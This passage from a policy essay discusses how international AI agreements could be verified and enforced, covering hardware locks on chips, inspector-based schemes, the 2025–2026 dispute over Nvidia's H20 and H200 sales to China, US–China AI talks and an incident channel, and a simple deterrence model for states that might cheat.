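| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Large-scale AI work, declared or hidden | Staff-based layers fairly soon, the rest after more research | Report violations, conduct interviews, gather intelligence |
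| Oxford scheme (Harack and colleagues) | What data centres compute | After about five years of serious effort | Examine the shared data centre and the monitoring hardware |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Size of training runs, location and use of chips, banned research | Once governments agree, which its authors say they aren't ready to do | Carry out surprise inspections and interviews, gather intelligence |

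All of these plans still need inspectors, and those that could start soonest depend most on people. Hardware therefore seems unlikely to make diplomacy unnecessary before AI becomes much more dangerous.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips for China

A dispute over Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, shows how a state may react when it suspects that a rival controls its hardware. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and to provide documents. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking them and shutting them down remotely. It also said American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking.

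TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia firmly denied the accusation. But the regulator was right about the lawmakers, because the Chip Security Act was already before Congress. By December Nvidia also had an optional location tool. This was very different from a secret off switch, but it was unlikely to reassure a government that already suspected Nvidia.

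Nvidia couldn't easily have proved that its chips had no back door, because that requires examining the whole design, which the company keeps secret. An open design like the one proposed for flexHEG would make this easier to prove.

It might not have settled the dispute, though, because security was probably only one of Beijing's concerns. After President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, Chinese firms ordered about 2 million of them for 2026. In January the Chinese authorities restricted purchases to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists several possible motives, including security, support for Chinese chipmakers and bargaining over trade. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had given China a strong reason not to buy the chips by arguing that sales would keep it dependent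 on American hardware and discourage its own chip industry.

By November 2026 Nvidia was selling few H200s to China, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that Chinese developers still used Nvidia's best chips by smuggling them or renting them in other countries, and that Huawei said its next AI chip would be ready early in 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules to stop the renting.

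The chips in the dispute had no lock, according to their maker. A lock that the United States designed and imposed would give China a much stronger reason to make its own chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a country can put locks on the chips it exports without the buyer's trust, and this may work for a while if the buyer has no alternative. But once the buyer can make good enough chips itself, only an agreement can bring those chips under the same rule.

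### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At their September meeting in Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "Super Intelligence".

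Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

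The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it needs its own rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former White House official Chris McGuire suggests that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

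When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed military AI. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both accounts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither side is committed to any particular limit by that phrase.

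The military pledge is welcome, but it concerns the kind of AI that is hardest to check. Harack and colleagues think that even five years of serious effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI weapons. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG chip inside a drone might report which limits its software contained, but they think it would be very hard to ensure that an army couldn't replace the chip when a war began. An agreement on the size of training runs would be much easier to verify, but the two governments had not announced one by early December.

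### A state that makes its own unlocked chips

Even if both governments accepted a lock and it worked perfectly, either could still order a batch of chips without it. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that no technical mechanism would stop a country with its own chip factories from doing this.

If a country's factories could make the equivalent of 1 million H100s a year, they could produce 250,000 without the lock before anyone noticed, assuming detection took three months. Once installed, these chips could do 10^26 operations in about 12 days at 40 per cent of full speed. Stationing foreign inspectors permanently in the factories would give much earlier warning, but the country would have to agree to let them in.

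A treaty would add a shared rule about which chips need locks. Without that rule, a state that makes unlocked chips has not broken any agreement. The rule would have to cover governments' own secret projects as well as private companies, since rivals fear the secret projects most.

A treaty can also establish how states give notice of a breach and what counts as evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusing an inspection itself a violation, and that other states may presume the refusing state is hiding something worse, as they do with nuclear technology. States can then respond before inspectors find any unlocked chips. Locked chips would help by providing reliable records, because a gap in the records would be a reason to ask for an inspection.

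The most important addition may be consequences. Suppose a state would gain G from cheating if nobody caught it, and would lose C, with no gain, if somebody did. If the chance of detection is p, cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × C.

Rival states can deter a state from cheating only if their chance of catching it, p, is at least G / (G + C), where G is the gain from cheating and C is the penalty beyond losing that gain. If there is no such penalty, they must catch every attempt, so the locks would have to be perfect. If the penalty equals the gain, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough, and if it is four times the gain, 20 per cent is enough. Imperfect locks and inspectors could therefore deter a state that faced a large penalty.

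Scher and colleagues would begin with penalties such as sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary the other members would disrupt the offender's AI development. Doing that to a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. Locked chips offer a milder penalty, because they could stop working unless the other members signed regular updates. But this would give each power a way to shut down its rival's data centres, and China accused Nvidia in 2025 of building such a capability into its chips. A state would probably accept this only if it had the same power over its rival, and if both sides had agreed in advance on when either could use it. In early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to report AI incidents to each other, but they had no common rule on AI chips that either could be penalised for breaking.
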